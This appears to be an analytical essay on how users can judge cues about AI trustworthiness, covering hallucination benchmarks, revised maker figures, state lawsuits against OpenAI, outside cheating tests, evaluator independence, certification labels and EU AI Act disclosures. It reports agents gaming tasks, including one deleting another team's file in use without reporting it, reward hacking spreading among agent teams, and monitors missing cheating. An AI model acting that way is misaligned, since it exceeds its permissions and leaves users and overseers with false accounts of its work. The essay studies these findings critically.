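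The test has some protection against makers who train their models on the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions and the firm's private ones had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for an earlier version of the test with 6,000 questions, says that an AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources. It also says that the firm conducts all its evaluations independently, but this does not show who pays the firm.

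Models guess partly because most tests encourage it. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones gives developers a reason to make their models attempt every question. At that time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for each incorrect one, on a version of the test that leaves out the questions most models had mastered.

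### Figures from the maker

The hallucination rates that OpenAI publishes for its models can change within an afternoon. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Copies saved up to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy saved at 5:20 p.m. gave rates of 2% and 9.4%. The new model's published rate thus went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth.

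OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, and the changes made the old model look better as well as the new one. Companies should correct mistakes in their figures, but readers who saw only the later copy would not have known that the figures had changed, and those who saw both copies could not have told which figures were better. A dated note explaining what had changed and why would have helped with both problems.

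A reader could also conclude that Astra's hallucination rate is 2% or that it is 59%. OpenAI reports the first figure for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis reports the second for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two organizations evidently count different things, which a reader can't tell from the name of the measure alone.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes the model as the best aligned in the world. A percentage can turn out to be wrong, but outsiders can't confirm or refute this claim until the company says which measure of alignment it means and which models it compared. Users should give it about as much weight as any other superlative in an advertisement.

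### Lawsuits over safety claims

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

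Florida's lawsuit disputes several of OpenAI's statements about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." According to PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising business, the complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, reports the allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan several killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

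These are one side's allegations, not findings, and the attorneys general chose the cases that best support them. In a June statement quoted in Fortune's (2026) report on an investigation by several states, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now includes "a more protective experience for minors" and safeguards that direct people in difficulty to real-world help.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because a company can build protections into a chatbot and those protections can fail. If they worked in 99% of 100,000 dangerous conversations, they would fail in 1,000, which is enough to lead to many complaints. The advertisement about teen protections would be true about what the product contains, but a parent would probably take it as a claim about how well her child is protected. To judge that, she needs the failure rate, which she can't learn from the advertisement or from the individual tragedies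 in a complaint.

Under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. This is a better standard for users than Liao and Sundar's truthfulness condition, which depends on intent. But a verdict would still be of limited use to someone choosing a chatbot. A company could lose because it exaggerated the merits of a fairly safe product, or win because it made no specific promises about a dangerous one.

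The complaint's evidence on reliability has a similar weakness. It cites an international study from October 2025 that, according to PPC Land's summary, found that chatbots including ChatGPT made errors or misrepresented the news in around 45% of inquiries about world events. The study supports the claim that chatbots were unreliable about news a year ago, but it combines several companies' products and doesn't concern medicine or children, so a parent can't learn much from it about whether the protections work.

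### Tests by outsiders

Makers profit from their own claims, so figures from others should be better cues. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the rate ranges from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

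Cheating here means satisfying whoever scores the work without achieving the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had done well.

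The difference between the top and the bottom of the ranking is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to Astra's, or close to the 8.0% that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan's figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide large differences, as the health app's 86% does. An agent would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of runs on every scenario, or if it always cheated on one scenario and never on the other 24. People whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the second agent, while everyone else could use it without worry. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so users who check these results can find out which kind of agent they have.

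Faisal writes that Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios", but Gray Swan's figure is a percentage of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of them would be less than one. The mistake does little harm, but it appeared within days of the launch and only one step from the source, and most users will hear about such tests through more intermediaries.

Even a correct figure applies only to conditions like those of the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of cheating by agents, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, perhaps because they could no longer find an honest solution. Simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The same agents would therefore look quite safe or rather unsafe depending on how carefully someone had set up the environment.

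A business that runs agents in teams could see far more cheating than tests of single agents would suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

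Testers also count different things as cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records cheating in its own evaluations when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another AI model to look for cheating and warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so its rates are lower bounds. If an agent deletes a colleague's file when no rule forbids it, Gray Swan might count that as cheating and the institute might not.

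The tracker is useful to someone choosing an agent to do her bookkeeping. She has good reason to prefer a model with a cheating rate near 1% to one with a rate above 50%, but little reason to choose between 4% and 8%. She shouldn't expect either rate in her own work, because Gray Swan has to write scenarios in which cheating is possible, and in many everyday tasks it isn't. The cheating rate is almost no help to the health app's user in judging whether an answer on sprains is right. Gray Swan's tests of sycophancy and manipulative design are more relevant to her. Models also rank differently on different tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

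### Who pays the testers

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Faisal notes that the company also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

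This is a reason to want someone unconnected to repeat the test, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a result. A tester who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have put Google near the top for resisting hidden instructions. Repeating the test is difficult at present because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. Readers therefore have to take the quality of the items on trust. One solution would be to give the items to a second laboratory that agrees not to publish them.

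The non-profit organisations that examine leading models face the same questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, one of these organisations, would get access similar to that of Anthropic's employees and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's reason is sensible. It can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so outsiders look at it and report their conclusions. The company also says that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially.

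Financial dependence can be indirect. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of this evaluator's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from AI developers themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. If it had disclosed only payments from companies, it could truthfully have reported 0%, and readers would not have learned about the 38% from employees. Those donors' wealth presumably depends partly on how their employers do, so the disclosure lets readers reasonably discount a favourable finding a little.

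Its policy follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that shared donors and frequent job moves tie many of these organisations to the AI industry. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in the standard. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. Whatever the rules, evaluators will also know that the company decides whether to invite them back.

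The last problem seems the most serious, because better disclosure would not solve it. Suppose an evaluator expects ten years of work from a company if its reports are mild and one year if they are harsh. Even if everyone knows this, the evaluator still has a reason to be mild. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the evaluator itself, or by fixing the term in advance so that a harsh report can't shorten it. But Bak-Coleman goes too far when he describes the evaluations as "clearly captured". A gap in a conflict-of-interest rule shows only that a biased evaluator could get through. To support his claim, he would need cases in which evaluators softened or withheld a finding.

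Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for the American broadcaster NPR that people also question the state of the science. This concern is separate from independence, because even a perfectly independent evaluator would mislead users if its test were bad.

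Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators verify or falsify them and report publicly. Apollo is itself an evaluator and stands to gain work from the idea, but the idea is good because it would give readers a definite result. The claims Apollo has in mind concern AI systems that covertly work against their developers. A patient benefits from checking these claims like everyone else, but it won't help her decide whether to believe the app about her blood test.

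### Labels and public relations

Few users will read a conflict-of-interest policy, and a label is meant to spare them the trouble. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI systems in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label raised people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them in both, and more so when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but would be less able to ease worries about how well a system performs.

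The experiment shows that labels change trust, but not whether they change it in the right direction, because the researchers did not compare responses to labels on good and bad systems. If a label raises trust by the same amount regardless of the system's quality, its usefulness depends entirely on the issuer's standards. The effect was stronger at high stakes, which makes a lax issuer more dangerous because its labels would raise trust most where errors do the most harm.

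Some critics think the standards are lax on purpose. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the European guidelines, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that trustworthy AI was "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He complained that the 52 experts who wrote the guidelines included only four ethicists and many industry representatives. He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons, but the final text no longer called anything non-negotiable. Even so, he considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

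Metzinger's account is good evidence that industry influenced what the guidelines rule out, but weaker evidence about any particular label. A company may seek a certificate purely for publicity, and the certificate may still be accurate, just as a restaurant may display its hygiene rating only because the rating is good. A finding that labelled systems are no better than others would support the charge. Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than other sites. Comparing AI systems with and without a "trustworthy AI" label in the same way would test the label far better than an argument about the motives of the people who invented it.

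### What European law makes companies disclose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required some disclosures from companies whether or not they want the publicity. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes Article 50 of the Act as four separate obligations:

- Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.
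- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must inform the people concerned.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, and a similar rule covers some published text on matters of public interest.

These duties apply whatever a system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The title refers to the common misunderstanding that the duties were postponed. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed several of the Act's deadlines but left most of Article 50 unchanged. It gave generative systems already on the market extra time to start marking their output, but that period ended on 2 December, according to *AI Act update*, a timeline by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

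The disclosures are easy to make and fairly easy to check, and a company that omits them risks a fine, so they should be truthful more often than voluntary claims are. But they are mostly about what something is rather than how good it is. A patient who is told that the health app is an AI system already knew that. The mark on the app's output may help a search engine recognise the text, but a marked answer is no more or less likely to be right than an unmarked one.

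Other duties in the Act come closer to what users need. Providers of high-risk systems must state their systems' accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. The amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as robot-assisted surgical devices. Once the duties apply, the instructions will go to whoever uses the system professionally. A bank will therefore receive the accuracy figure for its credit-scoring software, but the loan applicant, who bears much of the risk, may never see it.

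High-risk systems will also carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and kettles in Europe. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own system before applying the mark, so a user who assumes that an inspector has tested the software will be wrong. The mark will still be some evidence that a system complies with the Act if authorities punish false declarations.

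### Evidence that a cue deserves belief

A claim has to be precise enough to be proven wrong before it deserves belief. "Version 4.2 answered 95% of common questions and 50% of rare ones correctly in November" is precise enough if the company also says which questions it used and what it counted as correct. Someone with no stake in the result can then test the same version on new questions drawn from what patients actually ask.

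The number of questions a tester needs depends on the claim. With 400 common questions, she could establish an accuracy of 95% to within about two percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, she would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. A company that has checked only 200 answers doesn't have enough evidence to claim such a low rate, even if the claim is true.

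Whether users can rely on a kind of cue, such as a label, depends on how accurate it is across many products, which one successful check can't show. A researcher could repeat Edelman's comparison with 100 labelled health apps and 100 unlabelled ones, testing them all against the label's own standard. To test a maker's published figures, a researcher could measure the same systems again and record how often the results match and whether the errors mostly favour the maker.

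The researcher should then wait for the apps to change. When an update makes an app fail the standard, the issuer ought to withdraw the label, and the researcher can record how many days that takes. An issuer that withdraws labels within a week gives users a cue that stays up to date as the apps change. If an issuer has never withdrawn a label, either none of its certified apps has fallen below the standard or it isn't rechecking them. The second is much more likely, because companies replace the models in their apps so often.
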